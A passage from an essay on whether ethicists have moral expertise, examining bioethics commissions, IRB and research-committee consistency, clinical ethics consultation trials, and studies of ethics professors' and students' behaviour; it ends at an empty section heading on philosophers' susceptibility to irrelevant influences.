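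No change in British law is imminent. In June 2026 a government minister told the Lords that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session of Parliament.

### The President's Council under Leon Kass

In 2001 President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics and chose Kass to lead it. Kass had argued in 1997 that people's disgust at human cloning was a kind of wisdom. In April 2002, before the council had reported, Bush called for a ban on all human cloning.

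The council's report came out that July. All the members who voted opposed cloning to produce a child. Ten wanted a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for research, and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. If two of the ten had sided with the seven, the council would have recommended allowing the research under regulation.

Three years earlier, a commission appointed by Bill Clinton had recommended that the government fund stem cell research on embryos left over from IVF. The two groups were answering different questions, but both had to decide whether scientists may destroy embryos to help patients. They had access to the same science and philosophy, and the most obvious difference between them was who had appointed them.

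In 2004 the White House did not reappoint two members who had opposed the moratorium, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. Critics complained that the three new members were all more conservative. Kass denied that politics had influenced the choice. The council published the minority's arguments at length, and Bush's order had said that it need not reach a consensus, so Kass was not hiding disagreement. But the council's support for a moratorium reflected the president's choice of members more than what careful thinkers in general conclude.

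### The Guatemala inquiry

Barack Obama dissolved the council in 2009 and appointed a new commission under Amy Gutmann, a political philosopher and president of the University of Pennsylvania. Its best-known work began after the historian Susan Reverby found records of experiments in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948. The records were in the papers of John Cutler, a government doctor who later worked on the Tuskegee study. The American government apologized in October 2010, and Obama asked the commission to find out what had happened.

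The commission reported in 2011 that Cutler's team had deliberately exposed about 1,300 prisoners, soldiers, psychiatric patients and sex workers to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid. It found evidence that only about 700 of them received any treatment, and no sign that the researchers had asked for consent.

The commission avoided the usual objection to judging people of the 1940s by the standards of 2011, because it found evidence that some of the doctors knew at the time what they owed to research subjects. In 1943 and 1944 these doctors had infected prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea, after asking for volunteers, explaining the experiment and obtaining written consent. They did not do the same in Guatemala. A colleague also told Cutler that the Surgeon General had remarked, with apparent amusement, that they could not do such an experiment in the United States.

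The commission's inquiry was valuable, but it is weak evidence of moral expertise. The US government had apologized before the inquiry began, and almost everyone could see without an ethicist's help that infecting psychiatric patients with syphilis is wrong. The commission contributed mostly historical research. It had no power to compensate the victims, and in 2012 a federal court dismissed their lawsuit because the government was immune from such claims.

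### Adopted, lasting and right

Commissions often measure their success by whether governments follow their advice. Other measures are how long the advice remains in force and whether people now think it was correct, and the three often give different results.

| Recommendation | Adopted? | Lasted? | Thought right now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belmont principles for research, 1979 | yes | yes | widely |
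| Federal funding for IVF research, 1979 | no | – | people disagree |
| Warnock's 14-day limit, 1984 | yes, in 1990 | yes | people disagree |
| Warnock's anonymity for sperm and egg donors, 1984 | yes, in 1990 | no, ended for new donors in 2005 | mostly not |
| Kass council's ban on cloning children, 2002 | no federal law | – | almost universally |
| Kass council's moratorium on research cloning, 2002 | no | – | people disagree |

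Whether a commission's recommendations are adopted depends heavily on politics. The ban on cloning children failed in Congress even though the council unanimously supported it and about nine in ten Americans agreed. Many legislators would vote only for a ban that also covered cloning for research, which others refused to support. The Belmont principles were adopted more easily because newspapers had already made reform popular and the health department was already writing new rules.

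A rule can also last for reasons unrelated to its merits, as the 14-day limit on embryo research did when no laboratory could keep a human embryo alive that long.

Well-meaning experts can guess wrongly what other people will want to know, as doctors did when they hid cancer diagnoses and Warnock's committee did when it supported donor anonymity. The committee wanted to protect donors' privacy and the families they helped to create, but many of the children grew up wanting to know where they came from. Few people conceived this way could have said so to the committee in 1984, since their parents usually hadn't told them how they were conceived. Children conceived from donations made since 2005 can learn the donor's identity at 18, and Hansard records that the regulator now wants to make this information available from birth.

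Only the third question bears directly on moral expertise, and it is the hardest to answer. The people who declare a commission's advice correct are often bioethicists who learned their subject from its reports. Almost every student in the field reads the *Belmont Report*, for example. Benjamin points out that philosophers have long denied that agreement alone makes a position right, but he thinks informed, unforced agreement among people with different outlooks can add some weight. That makes the unanimous recommendations more credible than a moratorium that passed by ten votes to seven.

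The table can't show whether commissions judge better than the public, because pollsters rarely asked the public the questions the commissions considered. They did ask about cloning children, and the public and the commissions agreed.

### What policymakers want from ethicists

Neither Donald Trump, in his first term, nor Joe Biden appointed a successor to Obama's commission. State and local governments make most American public health decisions in any case. Levine and Shuman (2025) surveyed 1,105 state and local policymakers in autumn 2023 for *Policymakers' engagement with ethicists to improve public health in the United States*.

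| | Dealt with a bioethicist in the past year | Want more contact |
|---|---|---|
| Local elected officials | 12.1% | 40.1% |
| Local government managers | 6.6% | 40.0% |
| Civil servants in family support services | 14.2% | 47.9% |

Almost all of the officials had faced a hard decision about public health, such as how to share out scarce resources. Of the elected officials who had, 70% had consulted community leaders, 27% lobbyists or interest groups, and only 14.5% a bioethicist.

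The demand for more contact may be weaker than it looks. Only 11% to 17% of the people invited completed the survey, and those interested in ethics may have been more likely to respond. Respondents also read in the questionnaire that bioethicists "can offer counsel" on difficult choices, and they could say they wanted more advice without committing to use it. Even if the figures are accurate, they measure how much policymakers want ethicists' help, not how good that help would be.

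Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more contact with bioethicists (56% to 29% among elected officials). In all three groups, the most common worry was that bioethicists would push a political agenda, though most respondents did not share it. The next most common was that bioethicists would lack practical information. Officials who named a topic mostly wanted help with matters such as housing, mental health, vaccines and addiction. A local nurse or landlord may know more than a philosopher about what a policy on these matters would do.

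## Research review boards and hospital ethics committees

National commissions recommend general rules, but hospitals and universities have to decide about particular patients and experiments, and they often leave these decisions to a committee. An early committee in Seattle became famous for choosing which kidney patients would live, and six of its seven members were laypeople.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

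In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so that doctors could connect the same person to an artificial kidney repeatedly. Until then, permanent kidney failure had always been fatal. The treatment, called dialysis, cost about $15,000 a year, and machines were scarce. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* reports that when the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962, 60 patients needed its 12 places.

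The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients, so they asked the county medical society to appoint a committee. It chose seven people: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. They first met in summer 1961 and worked unpaid and anonymously. The minister, John Darrah, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Questions of Life and Death* that his first reaction to the invitation was "No, thank you!" A medical panel screened out unsuitable patients, and the doctors recommended excluding children and anyone over 45. Beyond that, one doctor told the journalist Shana Alexander (1962), "there were no guidelines, they were on their own".

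The committee began by listing the factors it would weigh, including age, sex, marital status, dependents, income, net worth, education, occupation and emotional stability. At its next meeting it decided to consider only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research. Church attendance was not on the list, but members brought it up. In her article for *Life* magazine, Alexander used members' memories to reconstruct a meeting at which they had two places for five candidates. The surgeon was impressed that one candidate, a small businessman with three children, was active in his church. The housewife pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) reports that the banker replied that those two had provided for their families, so their deaths would burden society less. The committee chose the businessman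 and an aircraft worker with six children.

The members wanted both to save whoever could contribute most to society and to avoid leaving dependents in need, and these aims often conflict. A good education and a successful career count in a patient's favour under the first aim, but the savings that often come with such a career count against him under the second. Alexander concluded that a candidate would do well to father many children, throw away all his money, and fall ill when few others were competing for a place.

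The article caused a national controversy. According to the medical magazine Proto (2020), critics objected that the committee's reasoning favoured married white people with children and steady jobs. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier complained in a 1967 law review article that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys", meaning that a solitary nonconformist would have had little chance of being selected. They did not know which selection method was best, but thought any general method they considered, including a lottery, was better than comparing people's social worth case by case.

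This criticism has held up. In 2009, advisers to the CDC who drafted guidance on allocating ventilators in a pandemic rejected judgments of overall social worth, citing the reaction to the Seattle committee. But the case is weaker evidence against lay judgment than it looks. The doctors had made similar comparisons themselves. They excluded children partly because each child would take a place from the head of a family. Money also limited who could be treated. By 1965 the center expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. At most other dialysis centers physicians did most of the voting, and nobody has shown that they chose better.

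Ethicists did not agree on an answer either. In 1969 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended considering a patient's family role and likely services to society, while Paul Ramsey and James Childress argued in 1970 for choosing at random among medically suitable patients. The laypeople on the committee had already considered random choice and decided against it. They had seriously discussed drawing straws at their first meeting, and the surgeon told Alexander that he had almost been ready to vote for it.

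More money eventually made the committee's choices unnecessary. Sanford says it stopped selecting patients in 1971, though University of Washington Magazine says 1967. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with permanent kidney failure.

### How review boards work

An institutional review board decides whether researchers at a hospital or university may carry out a proposed study on people. Such boards existed before the law required them. National Academies Press' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarizes a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, 70% of which predated the Public Health Service's 1966 policy requiring review. In 1974, after the Tuskegee scandal, Congress required the boards at institutions that received federal money for health research. In a report printed in the Federal Register in 1978, the commission that wrote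 the Belmont Report called them the "primary mechanism" for protecting research subjects.

Federal rules require a research review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. They do not require an ethicist. In a mid-1970s survey, 71% of members were biomedical or behavioural scientists. A review board is therefore more like a panel of researchers with some lay members than a panel of ethicists.

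The board can approve a study, demand changes or reject it. The University of Iowa's *IRB 01 Meeting Manual* (2025) begins with two conditions for approval. Researchers must minimize the risks, for example by using procedures that patients would undergo anyway, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge sought. The board must also check matters such as consent, privacy and the fair selection of subjects. The rules don't specify how much knowledge justifies how much risk, so members must judge this themselves.

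### One proposal, many boards

The simplest form of the stability test is whether the same facts get the same answer, and researchers have applied it to review boards for more than forty years. Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three flawed proposals to 32 American boards, 22 of which took part. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) compared the decisions of every board that reviewed one trial of ventilator settings. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) did the same for a study of how to improve hospital care. *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) tested committees in Britain, where one committee's approval covers every hospital in a study.

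| Study | Boards | Decisions on the same proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman and Katz, 1982 | 22 | a substantial number approved flawed designs |
| Silverman and colleagues, 2001 | 16 | 1 waived consent, 5 allowed consent by telephone, 3 allowed prisoners to take part |
| Patel and colleagues, 2013 | 14 | 12 used a faster review, 2 a full meeting; 11 sites had to document consent |
| Gale and colleagues, 2016 | 12 | 9 approved, 3 rejected |

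The British experiment is the best controlled. The members of the 12 committees did not know that others were reviewing the same application, and the researchers standardized their written replies to the committees' questions. The proposed trial would have randomly assigned premature babies either to continue receiving milk during a blood transfusion or to have feeding stopped. Hospitals differ on this because nobody knows which is safer. Staff would have explained the trial to parents and enrolled each baby unless the parents objected. Three committees rejected the trial because of this opt-out arrangement, which one of them called "recruitment without consent".

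If the question has one correct answer, at most nine of the 12 committees (75%) judged this proposal correctly, and only three (25%) did if refusing it was right. Two committees picked at random would have disagreed about 41% of the time (27 of the 66 possible pairs).

The two oldest studies in the table give some evidence of which boards were mistaken, which disagreement alone can't show. Goldman and Katz's proposals all had serious ethical problems, poor scientific designs and incomplete consent forms. Most of the boards objected to the forms but did not consistently find the same faults in them. The chair of one board replied that judging scientific design was not a board's job. That is a weak defence, since a study too badly designed to answer its question exposes people to risk for nothing. In the breathing-machine trial, only three of the 16 approved consent forms contained everything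 federal rules required, and two lacked four of the required elements. The boards that approved incomplete forms failed to apply a written rule, which should be easier than weighing a study's risks against the knowledge it might produce.

### How much of the variation is reasonable

Some differences between boards have innocent explanations. State laws differ on who may consent for an unconscious patient, and a hospital that treats many prisoners has more reason to consider them carefully than one that treats none. A board may also require a signed form to protect its institution from lawsuits, even if it doesn't believe spoken consent would be wrong. In the hospital-improvement study, the split between faster and full review concerned procedure more than ethics. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*,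 asked whether anyone should expect consistency in areas where standards were still changing, such as AIDS research. Some questions may also have more than one morally acceptable answer.

Local conditions can't explain the British result, because all 12 committees worked within one national system and judged the same trial. *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* also warns that separate reviews can lead hospitals to treat patients in the same trial differently with "no ethical justification".

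The United States now generally requires a single board to review a federally funded study at several sites. This saves time and treats subjects more uniformly, but it doesn't make the chosen board more reliable. Gale and colleagues observe that Britain's single-approval system largely hides the inconsistency between committees. They advise researchers who still think a rejection is mistaken to apply to another committee with a fuller justification. If each committee has an independent 75% chance of approving a trial, a researcher willing to try two has a 1 − 0.25², or about 94%, chance of approval, so persistence would matter more than the merits of the case.

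The feeding trial also allows a small comparison with the public. Parents who helped design it thought opt-out consent was appropriate. Nine committees eventually agreed with them and three did not. But these parents had chosen to work with the researchers, and other parents might have been less willing to accept enrolment by default.

### Trials of ethics consultation

Hospital ethics committees deal with individual patients and usually only give advice. They spread in the United States after 1976, when the New Jersey Supreme Court proposed that such a committee review the decision to take Karen Quinlan, a young woman with severe brain damage, off her ventilator. In an ethics consultation, one person or a small team talks to the people involved and tries to help them agree on what to do. Most consultants are doctors, nurses, social workers or chaplains, and few have a degree in ethics.

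Lawrence Schneiderman, a physician in San Diego, and his colleagues published the best-known trial in 2003. At seven American hospitals, they studied intensive-care patients whose treatment had caused a conflict over values, such as whether to continue life support. They offered ethics consultations for a randomly chosen half. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients* (2026), a review of such trials, gives the group sizes as 276 with the offer and 270 without.

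*Clinical ethics consultations*, a review of reported outcomes, reports that 173 of these patients (63%) died in hospital in the consultation group and 156 (58%) in the other group. Chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so the trial did not show an effect on mortality. But it was too small to rule one out, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 percentage points fewer deaths with consultation to 13 more.

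Among the patients who died, those in the consultation group had spent about a day and a half less in intensive care and three days less in hospital. Most of the staff and relatives involved said the consultations had helped. Schneiderman and colleagues called treatment given to patients who died before discharge "nonbeneficial". If that is right, consultation spared people useless and often unpleasant treatment. But calling the treatment nonbeneficial presupposes an answer to the moral question that families and doctors were arguing about. Two more days on a ventilator may let a daughter get home to say goodbye. The comparison among patients who died is also less reliable than the comparison of the full groups, because randomization doesn't ensure that those subgroups were alike.

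Other trials had similar results. *Association of Surrogate Decision-making Interventions for Critically Ill Adults* combined ten trials of ways to help relatives make decisions, not all of them ethics consultations. The risk of death was almost the same with and without help (ratio 1.03, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.08). Among patients who died, those whose relatives had help spent about two days less in intensive care. *To evaluate the effectiveness of health care ethics consultation* reported a trial of 62 patients in which survival was similar with and without consultation, but the consultation group as a whole had shorter stays.

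Starting consultations earlier may not help. *Communication tools for end-of-life decision-making in the intensive care unit* describes a trial that gave consultations to patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days, whether or not there was a dispute. The consultations did not significantly shorten the patients' stays.

### Speed, satisfaction and correct decisions

Researchers can measure how quickly boards work. The 12 committees that Gale and colleagues studied took a median of 14 working days from meeting to final decision. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* found a median of 38.5 days for two other proposals, ranging from 0 to 139.

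Evaluators can also ask people whether they are satisfied with review boards. In the 1970s survey, at least 96% of board members and researchers said review had protected subjects to some extent, but 49% of behavioural and social researchers thought boards made judgments they were not qualified to make. Boards that asked for more changes were less popular, so a lenient board could score well on satisfaction while protecting subjects poorly. Many of the changes achieved little. Boards often revised consent forms, but on average the new versions were no more readable or complete.

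*Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule* reports a study in which Lidz and colleagues observed board meetings to see whether members discussed the points that federal rules require them to settle. The boards discussed consent in nearly every review. But in 57% of reviews they did not discuss how the risks compared with the benefits, and in 60% they did not discuss whether the selection of subjects was fair. Members may have considered these points while reading the proposal beforehand, but their colleagues could hardly correct judgments that nobody had voiced.

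In the 1990s, a federal committee investigating radiation experiments came closest to checking whether boards decided correctly. Its reviewers reread 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993, and rated the ethical concerns from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). They gave 14% of the studies a 4 or 5, and all of those carried more than minimal risk. One common fault was a consent form that suggested an experimental drug might help the patient when this was very unlikely. However, the reviewers had only the documents, and their ratings were another set of expert opinions.

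A board's mistaken refusals are harder to detect than its mistaken approvals, because someone hurt in a dangerous study may complain, while patients who would have been helped by the results of a blocked study never find out. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, who identified 43 empirical studies of American boards, write that evaluating the boards is essential but difficult.

Research on consultation has the same gap. *Clinical ethics consultations* describes work in which consultants changed the treatment in at least half of the cases about an adult's competence to refuse it or about relatives deciding for a patient. This shows that the consultants had influence, but not that they used it well. A 2026 study, *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients*, still measured days in hospital, days on a ventilator, and time from consultation to withdrawal of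 life support. A better test would compare consultants' advice with wishes that patients had recorded before they fell ill, and check whether relatives deciding alone matched those wishes more or less often.

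## Whether ethics professors behave better than other people

Some of the ways ethics professors behave, such as whether they answer email, are fairly easy to check, unlike the quality of an ethics committee's advice, which is hard to assess. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Joshua Rust of Stetson University in Florida have made many checks of professors' behavior since the late 2000s. Their work is the main example of the conduct test.

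Studies of how ethics professors behave have nearly always compared them with other philosophers or with professors in other departments. These groups have similar jobs and schooling, so the comparison helps isolate the effect of studying ethics. It doesn't show how ethicists compare with the general public.

### Library books, elections and emails

*The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel 2013) summarizes the first study, in which Schwitzgebel searched the online catalogues of 32 leading academic libraries for 275 philosophy books obscure enough that mostly specialists would borrow them. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of the other philosophy books. The difference is barely statistically significant, missing books aren't always stolen, and the borrowers may have been graduate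 students rather than professors.

Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed passers-by at a 2007 meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Among respondents asked about ethicists in general, about 36% said that ethicists behaved better than other philosophers, 44% said about the same, and 19% said worse. Other respondents rated particular colleagues, chosen by alphabetical order. In this group, 44% rated the ethicist above a specialist in metaphysics or epistemology, and 30% rated the ethicist below. The ethicists' lead came mostly from respondents who worked on ethics themselves.

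Public records from five states showed that ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields each voted about 1.1 times a year. Political scientists voted 10% to 15% more often, so the method could detect a difference of that size.

Rust and Schwitzgebel sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, asking about things like office hours. Ethicists answered 62% of them, other philosophers 59% and other professors 58%. Chance could easily produce gaps this small, even with more than 3,000 messages. At philosophy conferences, people attending ethics sessions were about as likely as people at other sessions to talk during the presentation, slam the door or leave their cups behind. Those at environmental ethics sessions left less trash, but there were only 67 of them.

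Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 measures. They counted a breach of the relevant norm in 20.8% of 8,477 observations of ethicists and 21.1% of 9,568 observations of other philosophers. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points fewer breaches by ethicists to 0.8 more. Most of these observations concern emails and conference manners, so the narrow interval is good evidence that ethicists are about as polite as their colleagues, but much weaker evidence about how they act when more is at stake. Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledged that they measured what was convenient rather than, for example, whether ethicists speak gently to their children.

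### What professors said and did

In early 2009, Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a survey to 980 professors, and 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields replied. The survey covered eight issues: paying dues to an academic society, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating organs and blood, answering students' emails, giving to charity, and answering surveys honestly. For most of these issues, respondents first rated an action on a nine-point scale from "very morally bad" to "very morally good" and later described their own behaviour.

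In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) gave respondents a point for each of seven good behaviours they reported. Ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5. The groups differed more in their opinions than in these scores.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
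| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Average meals a week with it | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Never eat it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Gave at least 3% of income in 2008 | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Not being a registered organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
| Registered as an organ donor | 68% | 65% | 69% |

The figures for weekly meat meals are less reliable than they look. Of the respondents who said they ate meat once a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, but at most about 14% would have if their answers were accurate. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore put more weight on the question about the last evening meal, where the three groups barely differed.

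According to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019), Schwitzgebel has called this "cheeseburger ethics", after an imaginary professor who argues for vegetarianism and then goes to the cafeteria for a burger. In the survey, 27% of the ethicists who condemned eating meat had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of the other ethicists, so opinion and diet were clearly related.

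The same was true of professors outside philosophy. About 23% of those who condemned eating meat had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 51% of the rest. If 60% of these professors had condemned it, as the ethicists did, and each had eaten like colleagues who shared their opinion, about 34% would have eaten meat (0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 51%) instead of 45%. On these assumptions, even the very large difference in opinion would reduce meat-eating at dinner by only about 11 points. The ethicists' actual rate was 8 points lower, with a 95% interval from 18.5 points lower to 2.2 points higher. The survey was too small to rule out an effect of the ethicists' stricter opinions on what they ate. It also can't establish such an effect, since some people may condemn meat because they have already given it up.

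The results on charity are also unclear. Only 9% of ethicists said that a typical professor need not give anything, compared with about a quarter of the other professors, but ethicists reported giving roughly as much as professors outside philosophy. Half the survey's recipients were offered a $10 donation to charity if they replied. Ethicists replied at the same rate, 59%, with or without the offer. Only the other philosophers, who had reported giving the least, replied noticeably more often with the offer (67% against 59%).

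Ethicists were no more truthful than other philosophers about their own behaviour. In both groups, 56% gave at least one suspicious answer, such as claiming a membership that did not appear on the society's list. Philosophers with two or more suspicious answers condemned dishonest survey answers more strongly than the rest did. Of the 122 professors who said they answered every student's email and had received all three test messages, only 31% had answered all three. Some later explained that they had meant students they knew.

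### A survey in German-speaking countries

In 2014, Schwitzgebel and Rust noted that all the research had come from their own group. Schönegger and Wagner (2019) independently checked the findings in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, which surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. Their opinions were not consistently stricter either, and on some issues ethicists and other philosophers were more lenient than other professors.

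Vegetarianism was the exception, as the German-speaking ethicists held stricter views on it and reported acting on them. The small gap in the American survey may therefore have been real, though both surveys relied on professors' own reports of what they ate.

### Whether a class changes what students buy

An experiment on students can avoid the problem that ethicists chose their subject. Peter Singer, who in 1972 had used the question of eating meat to argue that moral expertise was possible, ran one at Riverside with Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Bradford Cokelet. Singer and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect.

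Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large courses into two groups. One group read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a film advocating vegetarianism. The other did the same with material on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, from before and after the classes. Contrary to what Schwitzgebel had expected, among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

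All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions in the earlier study were vegetarians, so students might have been responding to them or to the film rather than to the arguments. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, repeated the study with assistants of varied diets and showed a film of factory farms to only half the students. The share of students who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, and the film had no detectable effect on this increase. The share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51% to 42%, possibly by more among students who saw the film, and did not change among students who had not taken the courses. However, the researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students they taught, and those students may also have eaten meat elsewhere.

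The effect may not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of economics students at Occidental College in which a lesson on the climate and health effects of meat cut the share of meals containing it from about 58% to 54%, but the share had nearly recovered by the end of the academic year. Meat is also a favourable subject for such a study, because students' opinions about it are unsettled and those who decide to avoid it know exactly how. An earlier review by Schwitzgebel (2013), also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four studies of actual behaviour, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations. Together they suggested no overall effect.

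Students' meat purchases fell by 7 to 9 points after fifty minutes of ethics instruction. The American survey of professors found a difference of about that size in what ethicists eat, but the survey was too small to confirm it, so the two results may be consistent.

These experiments show that teaching can change behaviour, which is different from improving it. William Smith gave his lectures in Virginia partly to make students comfortable with slavery, and a similar study of his classes might have found that they had the effect he wanted.

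### Engineers who admit to more wrongdoing

One recent survey seems to suggest that ethics teaching makes people behave worse. Mazzola, Roy and Edwards (2026), in *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students’ priorities, ethical awareness*, surveyed people who had taken an elective ethics course at Virginia Tech between 2010 and 2020, and others from the same graduate programme who had not. Of those who had taken the course, 23 of 65 (35%) reported knowingly behaving unethically at least once, compared with 8 of 64 (13%) of those who had not. After adjustment for gender, experience, degree and year of enrolment, the gap was 23 percentage points (95% interval 9 to 39).

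The survey recorded what people admitted, and to admit wrongdoing, a person must have done something wrong, recognized it as wrong, and been willing to report it. If half of each group had behaved unethically, the result would follow if 70% of the wrongdoers who took the course recognized and reported their behavior, but only 25% of those who had not taken it did. The course could plausibly have had that effect. Students studied serious misconduct by engineers and scientists, and in a mock press conference many were surprised to find themselves deceiving the public about lead in drinking water. They also estimated that 25% of professionals in their field were unethical, compared with 15% in the comparison group, so they may have been using a wider definition.

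Mazzola and colleagues could not rule out a worse explanation, that hearing about so much misconduct made it seem normal. They also could not tell whether the two groups had differed from the start, because students chose whether to take the course and nobody questioned them before it. More of the people who took it had finished a PhD, which may have given them more opportunities for academic misconduct, although the adjustment should have dealt with some of this. Asking about specific acts, as Schwitzgebel and Rust did about dinner, would have reduced the problem of definitions but would not have made people more candid.

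### Why studying ethics might not improve conduct

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt cites the research on ethicists as support for his view that moral reasoning mostly justifies what people already feel and do. He compares reason to a lawyer who argues for whatever position the client holds. Ethicists' voting fits this view very well. They voted no more often than other professors, but their opinions about voting more closely matched how often they voted, as one would expect if they had talked themselves into approving of whatever they already did. The correlation between opinion and behavior was 0.36 for ethicists, 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors in other fields.

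The results on meat and charity fit Haidt's view poorly. People who reason only to excuse themselves have no motive to adopt standards they don't meet, yet many of the ethicists who condemned eating meat still ate it. The correlation between how much respondents thought a professor should give to charity and how much they gave was weaker among ethicists (0.33) than among professors outside philosophy (0.62). If the arguments themselves changed the students' minds, the classroom experiments also count against an extreme version of the view, which Haidt does not hold.

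Another possibility is that ethicists discover moral truths but are not moved to act on them. If their strict opinions are correct, this would explain why they hold them but behave like other people. It does not explain why, when all the issues are combined, opinion and behaviour were about as closely related among ethicists as in the other groups.

Rust and Schwitzgebel also suggest that reflection may improve behaviour only on the topics an ethicist works on. Many ethicists write about animals, but few write about answering email. The findings on tidier environmental ethicists and vegetarian German-speaking ethicists fit this explanation, though people who dislike litter may be more likely to take up environmental ethics.

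Reflection could also do roughly as much good as harm. A philosopher might reason that she should vote, but also that she may keep a library book. The missing books are the only result that suggests reflection does harm, and they are weak evidence. Alternatively, ethicists may start with weaker moral feelings than other people and use reasoning to compensate. Testing this would require following people from before they studied ethics, which none of these studies did.

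Another suggestion is that people learn through reasoning what they can get away with. A man sitting on the couch while his wife washes the dishes already knows that helping would be better, and he considers whether it is permissible to stay where he is. If reflection leads him to help about as often as it leads him to stay, he may do fewer impermissible things without doing more good overall. Since Schwitzgebel and Rust mostly counted good deeds, their studies could have missed this kind of improvement.

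### What conduct reveals about judgment

A doctor who smokes can still be right about the dangers of smoking, and medical research can show that he is. Max Scheler, a German philosopher quoted by Schönegger and Wagner, made a similar point when he said that signposts do not walk in the direction they point to. But a signpost's standing still doesn't show whether it points the right way, and ethics has no agreed standard for checking ethicists' judgments, so it is tempting to use their conduct as evidence instead.

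The similar behaviour of ethicists and other professors counts against ethicists' judgment only to the extent that better judgment would have improved their behaviour. In the survey, professors' moral opinions were only weakly related to how they behaved. The correlation across all the issues was about 0.2, so differences in opinion account for only about 4% of the differences in behaviour. Professors who said it was bad not to answer students' emails answered 63% of the test messages, and the rest answered 61%. If opinions have so little to do with behaviour, ethicists could have much better opinions than their colleagues and still behave almost identically.

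Regularly eating meat doesn't prove that an ethicist who condemns it is insincere, though philosophers who think that sincere moral judgments always motivate people might say it does. He may be giving in to temptation, like many smokers who believe that smoking is bad for them and try repeatedly to stop.

Most of the behaviour in these studies is also a poor test of expertise because the moral questions are easy. Everybody knows that one should return library books, and Singer had claimed that moral thinkers would do better on difficult questions, not simple ones. To score behaviour on a difficult question, researchers must first decide which answer is right. Schwitzgebel and Rust counted eating meat as a breach partly because most ethicists in their survey disapproved of it, which is reasonable for testing whether ethicists live by their own standards. But if eating meat is permissible,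 ethicists who avoid it because they think it is wrong would score well despite being mistaken.

Schwitzgebel has also looked at a case where the right answer is less in doubt, that of German professors in the 1930s. He did not find that ethicists were less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party. Refusing could be risky, so joining might show fear or ambition rather than bad judgment. Even so, this finding is more troubling than the results about email, because anyone who judged well had a strong reason to refuse.

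None of the studies directly compares ethicists' behaviour with the general public's across a range of issues. Professors of all kinds do vote far more often than the public. Among survey respondents whose records Schwitzgebel and Rust could find, 96% voted in the 2008 presidential election, compared with 62% of eligible Americans. Since professors outside philosophy voted as often as ethicists, the study of ethics can't explain that gap. The only other comparison relies on philosophers' opinions of members of their own profession. In the 2007 questionnaire, half the philosophers thought that ethicists behaved better than non-academics of similar background, and 18% thought they behaved worse.

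## Whether philosophers' moral judgments resist irrelevant influences

Researchers have tested philosophers' moral judgments by giving them the same cases in different orders or different words and checking whether their answers change. These tests are more direct evidence of how well philosophers judge moral questions than what ethics professors eat or how often they vote. In earlier experiments, ordinary people, mostly university students, had often changed their answers.

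### The expertise defence

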